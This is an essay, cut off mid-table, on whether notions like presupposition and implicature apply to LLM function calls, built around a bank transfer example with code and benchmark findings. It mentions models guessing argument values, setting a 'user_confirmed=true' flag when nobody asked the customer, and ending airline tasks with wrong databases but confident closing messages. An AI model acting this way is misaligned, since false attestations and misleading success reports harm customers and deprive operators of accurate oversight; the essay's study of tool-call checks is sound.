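# Presupposition and implicature in function calls read only by programs

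## What does a program do with a function call?

A function call, or tool call, is a structured message that a language model produces when it needs software to do something. The message names a function, such as `transfer` or `get_weather`, and supplies values, called arguments, for the function's parameters. Function calls let an assistant look up an order, send an email or move money instead of only writing about these actions.

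The reader of a function call is usually a program, here called the parser. It checks the call's form and runs the function, without inferring what the sender meant. Philosophers of language developed their accounts of meaning with human listeners in mind. A human listener infers much that the words leave out, such as what the speaker takes for granted, what she is hinting at and whether she is being honest. A function call looks much like an order or a report, but because the parser makes no such inferences, it is unclear how far notions such as presupposition, implicature and lying apply to calls. The answer has some practical importance, since some calls move money.

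### One call, from request to reply

Suppose a bank's customer writes to its assistant, "Please send 200 euros to Mara, her account is 4471." The model turns this into `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")`. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools, the model returns a call, the application runs the code, the application sends the output back to the model, and the model writes its final response or makes further calls.

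The list of tools comes first, then, before the model has written anything. The entry for `transfer` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "description": "Send money from the customer's account to another account.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "account": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "account"]
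  }
}
```

The part under `parameters` is the schema, the declared list of a function's parameters with their types and an indication of which ones the call must include. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, a benchmark of how well models learn to use badly documented tools, give a compact notation for the rest. A tool consists of a name *n*, documentation *d*, parameters *p* and executable code *e*. Given a user's request *q*, the model generates text *s* from the distribution

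`P(s | q, (n1, d1, p1), ..., (nk, dk, pk))`

The code *e* does not appear in the condition. The model has a description of `transfer` but no access to its implementation, so unless the description mentions it, the model has no information about whether the function looks up an account before sending money there. Descriptions often lack detail. Hallinan and colleagues point to older systems that depend on unwritten staff knowledge and to open marketplaces whose tools have inconsistent descriptions.

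The model generates the call token by token, as it does any other text, but the call omits the customer's "please", the currency and Mara because the schema has no place for them. The call also doesn't record where its arguments came from, so a guessed "4471" is identical to one copied from the customer's message. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the developer guide for the Claude models, Claude Opus is much more likely to ask when a request lacks a required value, while Claude Sonnet may ask or may infer one. Developers evidently know that models guess values, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, includes the sentence "Don't make assumptions about what values to plug into functions" in a sample set of instructions to a model.

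The schema check comes next, though part of it can happen while the model is still writing. In constrained decoding, the software rules out any token that would break the required format. Lambert reports that production systems often use this or a similar "strict mode" to enforce correct argument types. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises that the model will not omit a required key or invent a value where the schema lists the permitted ones. The program that offers the function must still do its own check. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of an open standard for connecting models to software, requires servers to validate all tool inputs.

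For the transfer, the check confirms that a function called `transfer` is available, that both required arguments are present, that 200 is a number and that "4471" is a string. It would reject `amount="two hundred"` but accept `account="banana"`. It would also accept the number of a closed account or a stranger's account, and an amount of minus 200.

A stricter schema can catch more of this. The developer could set a minimum amount, require four digits, or replace the free string with an enum, a closed list of permitted values, made up of this customer's saved payee accounts. OpenAI recommends using enums to make invalid states impossible to express, and also advises developers to drop a parameter when the application already knows its value. With the enum, a successful check would show that "4471" was a saved payee when the application built the list. It would not show that the account is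 Mara's, or that Mara is the person the customer wants to pay, because the check has no access to the conversation.

The program then matches the name `transfer` to a piece of code and runs it. In the notation above, the result is `r = e(args)`. The model passes on only the arguments, not the customer's message. What happens next depends on the code the programmer wrote inside the function. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of programming documentation, has a sample function called `delete-note` that is similar to the running example. Its schema accepts any string as the identifier of a note, so a call with the identifier "drafts" passes the schema check even though no such note exists. The function tries to delete the note, fails, and returns the message `Cannot delete "drafts": no such note`.

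A `transfer` function written the same way would look for account 4471 and return an error if the account did not exist. Functions that check their own preconditions are self-enforcing tools. A permissive tool executes any well-formed call, including one that the bank's written policy forbids.

An identifier also doesn't grant permission. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a shopping basket with the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`. It describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability", and advises servers that know who is calling to check on every call whether that caller may use the basket. This has mattered somewhat more since July, when a revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the session in which a server could keep information from earlier calls. A tool now issues an identifier, and the model passes it back as an argument in later calls. If the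 model miscopies it, the server receives another ordinary string.

The model gets back either a result or an error. The Model Context Protocol specification separates protocol errors, such as an unknown function or a malformed request, from tool execution errors, such as a departure date in the past. Client software should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call, and may also pass on protocol errors. An accepted proposal for the protocol, *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, classed failed input checks as tool execution errors because a model that sees the message can often fix the call without human help. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude receives a message about a missing `location` and tries again with the value filled in.

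Correction of this kind can lead a model to replace an invalid identifier with a valid but wrong one. Another sample function in Model Context Protocol's documentation responds to a bad identifier with a list of the good ones, and the model then retries with one that exists. This is harmless when the identifiers refer to notes. But if a bank's function returned "No account 4471. Known accounts: 4417, 4477", the model might retry with 4417, pass every check and pay the wrong person.

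If the call succeeds, the function returns something like "Transferred 200 to 4471". The application adds this to the conversation, and the model generates its reply from the original request, the call and the result. The customer reads, "I've sent 200 euros to Mara." The call didn't include Mara's name. The model took it from the customer's message, and no program has connected her with account 4471.

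### What the arguments are for

Real payment functions tend to have more than two parameters. A fuller version of the call might be `transfer(amount=200, account="4471", user_confirmed=true, memo="October rent")`, whose four arguments do different jobs. `account` identifies an object, and `amount` specifies the action. `user_confirmed=true` is an attestation argument, meaning one that attests a fact, in this case that the customer has agreed to the payment. `memo` is a comment, which the function stores or forwards without acting on it. A field named `reason` is often a comment too.

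Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* retells an example from Elizabeth Anscombe that illustrates the difference between specifying and attesting. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. By the checkout, both lists contain the same items. But if the cart doesn't match the husband's list, the husband has made a mistake in shopping, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has made a mistake in writing. The argument `amount=200` works like the husband's list, so if 180 euros arrive, something went wrong with the transfer. The argument `user_confirmed=true` works like the detective's list, so if nobody asked the customer, the error is in the argument.

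One call can therefore be both a request and a statement. Ordinary remarks can be both too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of telling someone that he is standing on your foot, which people normally take as a demand that he move. The hearer has to infer that demand from the remark, whereas the call has separate slots for the request and the statement.

The parser treats `user_confirmed` only as a switch, where `true` lets the transfer through and `false` stops it. But a developer named the field and described it as a record of what the customer did, and the model generates the value from that description. Unlike the position of a light switch, the value can therefore be wrong about what happened.

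An argument's job depends on the function, not on the argument's type. For example, `reason="duplicate"` is a comment if the bank only stores it, but it specifies the action if the code uses it to choose a refund procedure. The function's name also matters, because it can indicate what philosophers call force. "Shut the door!", "Is the door shut?" and "The door is shut" have the same content, but the first is an order, the second a question and the third an assertion. Similarly, `transfer`, `check_transfer` and `log_transfer` could all take an amount of 200 and the account "4471", and only the name would distinguish the order from the question and the report.

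### Some terms from philosophy and programming

One sentence *entails* another when the first cannot be true unless the second is also true. "Anna sold her car for 900 euros" entails that Anna sold her car. A call is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, but a report that it succeeded has entailments. For example, if `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` went through as specified, account 4471 received more than 100 euros.

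A *presupposition* is something an utterance takes for granted instead of stating, and it normally survives when someone negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "Anna's sister lives in Lyon", "Anna's sister doesn't live in Lyon" and "Does Anna's sister live in Lyon?" all take for granted that Anna has a sister. In `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")`, the obvious candidate for a presupposition is that "4471" names an account. However, theories of presupposition disagree about where such assumptions come from, and the call has no negative form to test.

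In programming, a *precondition* is a condition that must hold before a function runs for its result to be correct. The preconditions of `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` include that the account exists and that the customer has 200 euros to send. Whether they hold does not depend on what the sender takes for granted, so a precondition on a function does not imply a presupposition in a call to it.

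A *conversational implicature* is something a speaker means without saying it, and a hearer can work it out by assuming the speaker is cooperating. If a teacher asks Tom whether he has read both chapters and he replies "I've read the first", she gathers that he hasn't read the second. Similarly, a clerk who reads `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` and has the invoice for 400 might well gather that the sender wants to hold back the other half for now.

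The British philosopher Paul Grice spelled out what cooperation involves in four groups of norms, which he called maxims.

| Maxims | What they ask of a speaker | An everyday breach | A call with a similar fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | Telling a tourist that the museum is open without knowing | `user_confirmed=true` when nobody asked the customer |
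| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more | Giving a visitor the street without the house number | `transfer` without its optional `currency`, when the customer named dollars |
| Relation | Be relevant | Answering a question about trains with a remark about football | `get_weather(location="Paris")` when the customer wants to pay rent |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Reading out the steps of a recipe in the wrong order | `date="03/04/2026"`, which could fall in March or April |

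The last column is only an analogy. These calls would serve the customer badly, but that alone doesn't show that their sender has broken a norm of conversation.

### Three readers

A parser compares the arguments with the schema, runs the function and does nothing more. A human clerk who found the same four items on a slip of paper (200, account 4471, confirmed, "October rent") might notice that account 4471 belongs to a garage, wonder why anyone would pay rent to a garage, and phone the customer. Her instructions are no fuller than the parser's, but she also uses what she knows about rent and garages and assumes that the sender had a sensible purpose.

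A language model is a third kind of reader, and it receives function calls more often than one might expect. Some tools themselves run on language models, as Hallinan and colleagues note of certain search services. The model that wrote the call also reads it again, because the call appears beside the result in the text from which the model generates its reply. A language model can connect "October rent" with a garage much as the clerk does. It can also infer a connection that nobody intended, just as it can fill in a missing argument.

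People may also see the call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before sending the call, and that a human always be able to refuse it. A customer who sees these inputs can recognise that 4471 is not Mara's account.

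## Does transfer(amount, account) presuppose that the account exists?

A clerk who finds a note reading "Send 200 euros to account 4471" will assume that account 4471 exists. The call `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` seems to carry the same assumption, which can be explained in three ways. The semantic answer is that the meaning of `transfer` includes a presupposition that the account exists. The speaker answer is that whoever sends the call presupposes it. The precondition answer is only that the transfer needs an account to work.

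When only a program reads the call, the account's existence is best described as a precondition. Calling it a semantic presupposition mostly renames that precondition. A particular sender may presuppose that the account exists, but the call alone doesn't establish this.

### Transfer as a partial function

The semantic answer goes back to a dispute about the phrase "the King of France". Peter Strawson, developing an idea of Gottlob Frege's, argued in 1950 that "The King of France is bald" is neither true nor false, because there is no such king. Under the definition that grew out of this view, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), sentence A presupposes sentence B if B is true whenever A is either true or false.

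A call is neither true nor false even when everything goes well, so Strawson's definition doesn't apply to it directly. Later theorists restated the idea in terms of partial functions, which suit calls better. A partial function has no value for some inputs. Division is one, since 10/0 has no value. In 1983 the linguist Irene Heim treated whole sentences as partial functions that turn one context into another. A context here is the set of possible situations that the shared assumptions of the people talking leave open. Rothschild, in *Presupposition*, works through the example "John stopped smoking", which in slightly simplified notation comes out as follows:

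```
stopped(c) has a value only if John used to smoke in every situation in c
stopped(c) = the situations in c in which John no longer smokes
```

If the speakers haven't settled whether John ever smoked, the sentence has no value in their context, and the utterance is out of place. Simons (2022), in *On Heim's “On the Projection Problem for Presuppositions”*, explains that the linguist Lauri Karttunen had earlier described such requirements as admittance conditions, which a context must satisfy before the sentence can add information to it.

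`transfer` can have an entry of the same form. Let *s* be the state of the bank's records before the call, *n* the amount and *a* the account number.

```
transfer(n, a)(s) has a value only if, in s,
    n is greater than 0,
    a is the number of an open account, and
    the customer's balance is at least n
transfer(n, a)(s) = s with n moved from the customer's account to a
```

The second condition is the one in question. The schema check covers only a small part of this domain.

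The two entries look alike, but *c* contains what people accept and *s* contains what the bank has recorded. Suppose the customer mistypes Mara's number and enters the number of a stranger's new account. Nobody in the conversation assumes that the stranger's account exists, yet the transfer goes through. Or suppose the customer and the assistant are both sure that an account exists, although the bank closed it last week. Their shared assumptions would admit the sentence "The money is going to that account", but the transfer fails.

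A defender of the semantic answer could return to Strawson's definition, which depends on how things are, not on what anyone accepts. On that definition, however, the domain of `transfer` gives the call too many presuppositions. The call would presuppose that the customer has 200 euros just as it presupposes that the account exists. If the entry also listed everything else the code needs, the call would presuppose that the database is running, and "presupposition" would mean the same as "precondition".

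### What a command takes for granted

Perhaps the comparison with statements is unfair, since a call is closer to a command. Commands also have presuppositions. "Close the door" presupposes that there is a door, and usually that it is open. Robert Stalnaker, whose account of presupposition underlies the speaker answer, also held that requests and commands rest on an assumed background (Stalnaker 1973).

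Strawson's definition needs a small change here, because commands aren't true or false. One could say that a command presupposes whatever must be true for someone to obey or disobey it. If a room has no door, a person who hears "Close the door" and stays in her chair has neither obeyed nor disobeyed the command.

This version is still too broad. Nobody can obey "Send 200 euros to account 4471" without 200 euros, or during a power cut. Negating the command separates the account from the money. "Don't send 200 euros to account 4471" still suggests that there is an account 4471, but not that the customer has 200 euros to send. The account's existence therefore behaves like a presupposition of the command, while a sufficient balance behaves like a mere condition for carrying it out.

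"Don't send 200 euros to account 4471" suggests that the account exists, but the speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding "because there's no such account". Presuppositions normally behave this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that speakers can usually cancel a presupposition when its source is inside a negation or a conditional, but not when it stands alone. For example, "Send 200 euros to account 4471, which doesn't exist" is a strange request.

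The transfer fails if either the account or the money is missing. No feature of `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` marks one of these conditions as background and the other as a practical requirement. A programmer could give them different error codes, but she could do that for any two conditions. The lack of any such marking in the call is the main reason to prefer the precondition answer.

### Calls inside conditions

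Linguists also test for presupposition with questions, with "maybe" and with conditionals. They say that a presupposition *projects* when it survives as a presupposition of the larger sentence. A function call has no "not" and no "maybe", but a programmer can put it behind a condition, or guard:

```python
if exists("4471"):
    transfer(200, "4471")
```

If account 4471 doesn't exist, this code does nothing and finishes normally. So the two lines together don't require the account to exist, although the second line by itself does. Similarly, in English, "Tom's son is away" presupposes that Tom has a son, but "If Tom has a son, his son is away" does not.

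Karttunen formulated rules for conditionals like this in the 1970s, and Heim showed how to derive them from partial functions. In Rothschild's version, if sentence A presupposes *p*, then "if B, then A" is acceptable in a context exactly when that context entails "if B, then *p*". For the guarded transfer, B and *p* are both "account 4471 exists". Every context entails that if the account exists, it exists, so the conditional as a whole doesn't presuppose that the account exists.

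This agreement doesn't show that the call has a presupposition. A guard such as `if balance >= 200:` removes the need for a sufficient balance in the same way, and `if x != 0:` makes it safe to divide by *x*. Ordinary entailments also disappear inside conditionals. "Anna sold her car for 900 euros" entails that she received money for it, but "If Anna sold her car for 900 euros, she can pay the rent" does not.

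It is more useful to try a guard that has nothing to do with the account:

```python
if is_weekday():
    transfer(200, "4471")
```

By the Karttunen and Heim rule, this should require only that *if* it is a weekday, account 4471 exists. The code behaves that way, since on a Sunday it finishes without an error whether or not the account exists. But people don't understand English conditionals this way. Someone who hears "If it's a weekday, Tom's son is at school" will conclude that Tom has a son, whatever day it is.

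The linguist Bart Geurts named this mismatch the proviso problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "If Theo is a scuba diver, then he will bring his wet suit" suggests only that Theo has a wet suit if he dives, while "If Theo is in a generous mood, then he will bring his wet suit" suggests that he has one whatever his mood. This may be because listeners consider what the speaker could plausibly be assuming. Divers tend to own wet suits, but it would be odd to assume that Theo's owning one depends on his mood.

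So code follows the formal rule more closely than English speakers do. The listener goes beyond the rule because she is thinking about a speaker, whereas the program evaluates the guard and then runs or skips the next line. If presupposition were only a matter of domain conditions, we would expect people to draw only the weaker conclusion too.

The order of the parts also matters in both cases. "Tom has a son and his son is away" is fine, but "Tom's son is away and he has a son" is odd. If a Python function `is_frozen` raises an error for unknown accounts, `exists("4471") and is_frozen("4471")` is safe because Python evaluates `and` from left to right and stops at the first false value. The reverse order fails if the account doesn't exist.

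Stanley Peters observed in 1979 that one can reproduce Karttunen's rules with a logic that has three possibilities (true, false and no value) and evaluates a sentence from left to right. The logician Stephen Kleene had earlier described two other systems. The three differ in how they treat "A and B" when one part has no value.

| | Weak Kleene | Peters | Strong Kleene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is false, B has no value | no value | false | false |
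| A has no value, B is false | no value | no value | false |

Python's `and` matches the middle column. Weak Kleene corresponds to a language that always evaluates both parts, and Strong Kleene to one that evaluates them in parallel and uses whichever result determines the answer. Programmers chose left-to-right evaluation because it takes little computation and lets them write guards. So a similar order of processing can produce similar patterns even when there is no similarity in what the sender takes for granted.

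Even a good guard is less secure than its English counterpart, because many programs can access a bank's records at once. Someone else may close the account between `exists("4471")` and `transfer(200, "4471")`. In Heim's system, "Tom has a son" changes the context, and the next clause starts from that changed context before anyone else can alter it.

When a language model sends the call, the guard is usually outside it. The model may call `get_account` first and send the transfer only if the lookup succeeds. The transfer call is then identical to one from a model that skipped the lookup. Whether the call also presupposes that someone has verified the account is a separate question.

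### The number or the function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists names among the expressions that trigger presuppositions. For example, "The author is Julius Seidensticker" presupposes that Julius Seidensticker exists. If an account number such as "4471" is a kind of name, the presupposition could come from the argument, whatever function it appears in.

The account string probably isn't the source of the presupposition that the account exists, because the same string appears in calls with different conditions. `create_account("4471")` requires that account 4471 *not* exist, since a bank can't give two accounts the same number, and `exists("4471")` works either way.

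Python's `open` function is an everyday example of this. `open("notes.txt", "r")` opens a file for reading and raises an error if the file doesn't exist. With `"w"`, for writing, Python creates the file if it's missing. With `"x"`, for exclusive creation, it raises an error if the file already exists. The second argument therefore determines whether the file must exist, must not exist, or neither.

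In most English sentences, using a name presupposes that its bearer exists. Special constructions such as "Does Atlantis exist?" and "Call the baby Tom" are exceptions. A string in a function call carries no such presupposition until some code uses it to look something up.

Computational linguists have also described names as lookups. *Presupposition Accommodation as Exception Handling* (de Groote and Lebedeva, 2010) represents "John" as `sel(named "John")`. The function `sel` searches the environment, a list of the individuals mentioned so far and what the listener has learned about them, and returns one named John. On this analysis the search is part of the name's meaning, whereas in the transfer call it is part of the code of `transfer`.

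It is possible to write code that is closer to the English pattern:

```python
transfer(200, find_account("4471"))
```

Python evaluates the argument `find_account` before it runs `transfer`. If `find_account` raises an error, `transfer` never starts, and the same argument would cause the same error in a call to any other function. In this case, the condition that the account exists does come from the argument. But the structured messages that models send normally contain plain values such as `"4471"`, so the lookup happens later, inside the function.

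### When the account is missing

A programmer has to decide what `transfer` does if it can't find the account. These are three possible versions:

```python
def transfer_or_raise(amount, account):
    if account not in accounts:
        raise NoSuchAccount(account)
    move(amount, account)
    return True

def transfer_or_false(amount, account):
    if account not in accounts:
        return False
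    move(amount, account)
    return True

def transfer_or_create(amount, account):
    if account not in accounts:
        accounts[account] = 0
    move(amount, account)
    return True
```

`transfer_or_raise` resembles Strawson's view. When the account is missing, it raises an exception, which other code may handle, instead of returning `True` or `False`.

`transfer_or_false` resembles Bertrand Russell's view, which Strawson was attacking. In 1905 Russell analysed "The King of France is bald" as a claim that there is a king of France and that he is bald. The sentence is therefore false, because there is no king of France. Likewise, `True` from this function means that the account exists and the money has moved, and `False` means that at least one of these is untrue.

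The difference between the two views has practical consequences for functions that return true or false. Suppose `is_frozen("4471")` returns `False` for a missing account. Then `not is_frozen("4471")` is `True`, and a program that pays every account that isn't frozen will try to pay one that doesn't exist. If `is_frozen` raises an error instead, `not is_frozen("4471")` raises it too, so the requirement that the account exist survives negation, as a presupposition should.

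However, a broken network connection also causes an error with or without `not`, so the negation test applied to code picks out everything that can stop a function. A failed call differs from a sentence in Strawson's gap between true and false because it tends to come with an explanation and can have side effects. For example, badly written code may withdraw 200 euros from the customer's account before checking that the receiving account exists.

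Russell's view also fits the call itself poorly, because a false sentence makes a false claim, and the sender of a transfer hasn't claimed that the transfer took place. The value `False` belongs to the report that the call returns. Russell's analysis fits that report quite well, since "200 euros went to account 4471" seems plainly false if there is no such account.

`transfer_or_create` resembles accommodation, in which a listener supplies a missing presupposition and carries on. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister", most people who didn't know about the sister will accept that the sister exists. Karttunen and Stalnaker described the process in 1974, and David Lewis named it in 1979. *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (von Fintel, 2006) describes it as an adjustment that happens "quietly and without fuss".

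de Groote and Lebedeva model accommodation with the same mechanism that programmers use for errors. In their example, a story begins with "This story is about John" and continues with "John loves Mary". The search for John succeeds. The search for Mary fails and raises an exception, which carries the property that the search was looking for, being named Mary. The exception handler adds a new individual with that property to the environment and processes the sentence again. This time the search succeeds. For a transfer, the procedure would look like this:

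```python
try:
    transfer_or_raise(200, "4471")
except NoSuchAccount:
    create_account("4471")
    transfer_or_raise(200, "4471")
```

The result is the same as with `transfer_or_create`. The handler resembles a listener who accommodates a presupposition, but listeners are more selective than the handler, which would create account "banana" as readily as account 4471. Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron point out in *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?* that linguists have known since Lewis that controversial or surprising information resists accommodation. A listener who accepts without comment that a colleague has a sister will probably interrupt one who says "I have to pick up my giraffe".

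Listeners also find it hard to accommodate expressions with little descriptive content. The linguist Rob van der Sandt counted names among these, and a bare account number is about as uninformative as a name can be. Names are easier to accommodate at the beginning of a story, where the audience expects unfamiliar characters. A clerk who came across an unknown account number would want to know whose account it was supposed to be.

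Accommodation also changes less than `transfer_or_create` does. A listener who accepts that her colleague has a sister changes only her own assumptions, not whether the sister exists. `transfer_or_create` comes close to creating the account itself, because a bank account is largely a matter of what the bank has recorded. It doesn't create an owner, though, so the 200 euros are now in an account that belongs to nobody. A program that automatically adds an unknown person to an address book is closer to accommodation, because whether that person exists doesn't depend on the new record.

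On the usual view, listeners accommodate because a sentence requires something of the context, and they repair the context to meet that requirement. Simons, in a critical analysis of Stalnaker's work, argues that Stalnaker's views lead instead to the conclusion that people accommodate because they want to remove differences between what they and others take for granted. If that is right, a program that automatically creates a record isn't accommodating, since it takes nothing for granted and has no interest in agreeing with the sender.

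The three versions also create a problem for the semantic answer. The message is the same for all three, and the model sending it normally has no access to the code. If the bank replaced `transfer_or_raise` with `transfer_or_create`, an identical call would lose its presupposition. Words don't usually change their meaning without any of their users being able to notice.

The best reply is that the tool's description fixes the meaning, whether or not the code matches it. If the description is "Send money to an existing account", developer and model share something like a convention, and `transfer_or_create` violates it. On this view, calls to well-documented tools still carry a presupposition of sorts. The reply doesn't help if the description is "Send money from the customer's account to another account", because that doesn't specify what should happen if the other account doesn't exist.

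### Can the sender presuppose it?

Stalnaker attributed presuppositions to speakers rather than sentences, so what is presupposed can vary while the words stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the verb "know". Someone who says "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive" normally presupposes that Luke was alive. But a general who said "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive" did not presuppose that Omar was alive, and added that he didn't know if Omar was dead either.

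Calls vary in the same way. A bank employee who types `transfer(200, "4471")` to pay a bill takes for granted that the account exists. A tester may type the same call because she believes the account doesn't exist and wants to see the error message. So the speaker answer can be right about the employee and wrong about the tester, and the call alone doesn't show which of them typed it.

Even the employee only partly fits Stalnaker's definition of presupposition. *Common Ground* describes presupposing something as taking it for granted, or at least acting as if one does, as background that the participants in a conversation share. The employee takes the account's existence for granted, but she needn't suppose that the parser does too. People also take things for granted outside conversation. Someone who puts her key in a lock, for example, assumes that it is the right door without treating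 this as shared background.

*Presupposition without common ground* avoids this requirement by treating presupposition as a property of utterances rather than a constraint on what the participants share. But it also favours explaining many central cases as conversational inferences, and a call that only a parser reads has no audience to make those inferences.

Programs can compute presuppositions. *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities* (Marcu, 1994) describes one that takes a logical translation of a sentence, together with knowledge about its words, and computes what the sentence presupposes. It also flags oddities such as "John regrets that Mary came to the party, but she didn't come." A bank could in principle run something similar on its incoming calls, but an ordinary parser has no such step, and the transfer doesn't require one.

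If the sender is a language model, it is also unclear whether it can take anything for granted. Simons distinguishes two definitions of presupposition in Stalnaker's work, and they give different results here. The familiar one describes a speaker's attitude towards the common ground that the participants share. Whether language models have attitudes is disputed, and a function call isn't enough evidence to decide.

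Under the earlier definition, from Stalnaker's 1973 paper, a speaker presupposes something if she is disposed to use language as if she took it for granted and as if she assumed that her audience recognised this. The first half could be true of a model. If a model never checks whether account 4471 exists, calls it "Mara's account" in its messages, and reacts to a "no such account" error by looking for a typo, it is behaving as if the account's existence were settled.

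One call can't show such a disposition, since a guessed account number looks the same as a copied one. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the circumstances, for example by adding a remark that the account may be closed, and see whether the model still sends the call. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) reports experiments of roughly this kind on false assumptions in users' requests.

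In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how people and language models judge presuppositions in ordinary sentences. They gave 120 native English speakers and four models 90 conditional sentences similar to the ones about Theo. One was "If Daniel drinks tea, he will make tea for his sister", where drinking tea has no bearing on whether Daniel has a sister. People and models rated, from 0 to 7, how likely the presupposition was to be true, and the models also wrote out their reasoning. Another model graded that reasoning against a checklist based on linguistic theory.

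The models whose ratings were closest to the human ones often gave incoherent reasons, while models that reasoned better gave less human-like ratings. Azin and colleagues suggest that the good ratings may come from matching surface patterns. The grading was imperfect, since two linguistics students who checked a sample agreed with about 79% of the grading model's decisions. The study also tested models as readers of presuppositions, not as senders of calls. The results are still a reason not to infer an attitude from human-like behaviour. The dispositional definition is less affected, because it depends only on how the speaker is disposed to behave.

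The second half of that definition is harder to satisfy because it requires the speaker to act as if an audience recognised what the speaker is taking for granted. It is hard to say what acting that way would consist of in a call to a parser. But when the assistant tells the customer "I'm sending 200 euros to Mara's account", the customer can notice the assumption and reply that Mara closed that account last week.

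## Does the call presuppose that the account has been verified?

The call `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` is the same whether or not the language model that sent it looked up the account first. A careful clerk looks up a new payee's account before she sends money to it, and a colleague who sees the payment later will probably assume that she did. Someone who finds the call in a log may assume the same of the model.

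The bare call doesn't presuppose that anyone has verified the account. If the sender has a duty to check, it normally comes from the policy of the assistant's operator. The more reliably the model follows that policy, the more safely a reader can infer that a check took place. Developers can make this inference safer by changing the function so that a transfer without a check fails.

### Four conditions on one transfer

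Someone who asks whether account 4471 is all right could mean any of four conditions, and any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

| Condition | What it depends on | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The account exists | The bank's records now | Mara closed it an hour after the assistant checked it |
| It is the intended account | Whom the customer wants to pay | It belongs to a different Mara, and neither the assistant nor the customer noticed |
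| Someone has verified it | What the sender or someone else did earlier | The model guessed the number and happened to be right |
| The transfer is authorised | The customer's consent and the bank's rules | The customer asked the assistant to prepare the payment and wait |

The third condition differs from the others because it can fail even when the payment is correct. If the model guesses the account correctly, Mara still gets her 200 euros. "Verified" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a check took place or that the account passed it. A check may also cover less than people assume. Looking up 4471 shows that the account is open, but to show that it belongs to Mara, the result must include the owner's name and the model must compare that name with the customer's message.

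Some English expressions presuppose something about past conduct. Because of the word "again", both "Check the account again" and "Don't check the account again" take for granted that someone has already checked it. Some functions have a similar requirement. For example, `retry_transfer(transfer_id="t81")` needs an earlier transfer to retry. But `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` contains nothing comparable, and neither does its English counterpart. "Send 200 euros to account 4471, I haven't checked it" is a careless request, but not a strange one. It would be strange if the speaker added that the account didn't exist.

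### Where a duty to check could come from

The act of requesting a transfer might presuppose a check even if the words don't. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1969 that each kind of speech act has preparatory conditions, and that the act is defective if they don't hold. For a request, the main ones are that the hearer is able to do what the speaker asks, and that it isn't obvious that the hearer would do it anyway. The first condition requires the account to exist, because a bank can't pay into it otherwise, but it doesn't require verification, because a bank can pay into an account that nobody has checked.

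Some requests seem to require an earlier step. A pharmacist who receives a prescription, for example, assumes that a doctor has assessed the patient. But this requirement comes from the rules of medicine, not from the act of requesting, since someone can ask a neighbour for an aspirin without having seen a doctor.

A second possibility is that the sender should have evidence. Someone who tells a tourist that the museum is open gives the tourist reason to think she knows, and Searle counted having evidence among the preparatory conditions of assertions. But `transfer(amount=200, account="4471")` is not an assertion, so the norm applies more naturally to an attestation argument such as `account_verified=true`, or to the assistant's later message "I've sent 200 euros to Mara", from which the customer may infer that the assistant knew whose account it was.

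One could extend the norm from assertion to action, so that people should have some reason to think an account number is right before sending money to it. This is sensible, but it applies whether or not anyone is communicating, as when someone chooses a bottle from a medicine cabinet. It also requires less than verification, because a model that copies "4471" from the customer's message has the customer's word as evidence that the number is right, even if it hasn't checked anything.

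The operator's policy better explains why a call might suggest that the account has been verified. Suppose a bank instructs its assistant to look up every new payee before the first transfer. A transfer call from this assistant is then some evidence of a lookup, while an identical call from another bank's assistant may not be. The difference comes from the instructions, which the parser needn't have access to. The strength of the evidence depends on how often models follow such instructions when nothing enforces them.

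### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this with airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model serves simulated customers by calling tools. The airline tools are permissive. `cancel_reservation` may check that a booking exists before cancelling it, but it doesn't check the airline's rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken. Those rules appear only in a written policy that the model is instructed to follow. The benchmark's retail tools, by contrast, mostly enforce their own rules. For example, the cancellation tool returns an error and changes nothing if an order is no longer pending.

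The main experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In 78% of its failures on the airline tasks, the final database was wrong even though no tool had returned an error. An operator reading the record of such a run would see accepted calls and often a confident closing message.

Reddy and colleagues then added checks, which they call gates, between the model and the tools. A gate is a small piece of ordinary code:

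`g(tool_name, args, db_state) → {allow, reject}`

A gate reads the proposed call and the current database, writes nothing and doesn't consult a language model. If the gate rejects the call, the tool doesn't run. The model receives the reason and can try something else. Three of the four gates enforced rules on cancellations, baggage and the number of passengers. The fourth blocked changes to any record that the model hadn't read during the session.

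With these gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The table compares this with the other experiments, two of which used different gates suited to their tools.

| Tasks | Trials or entries per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Airline, GPT-4o mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
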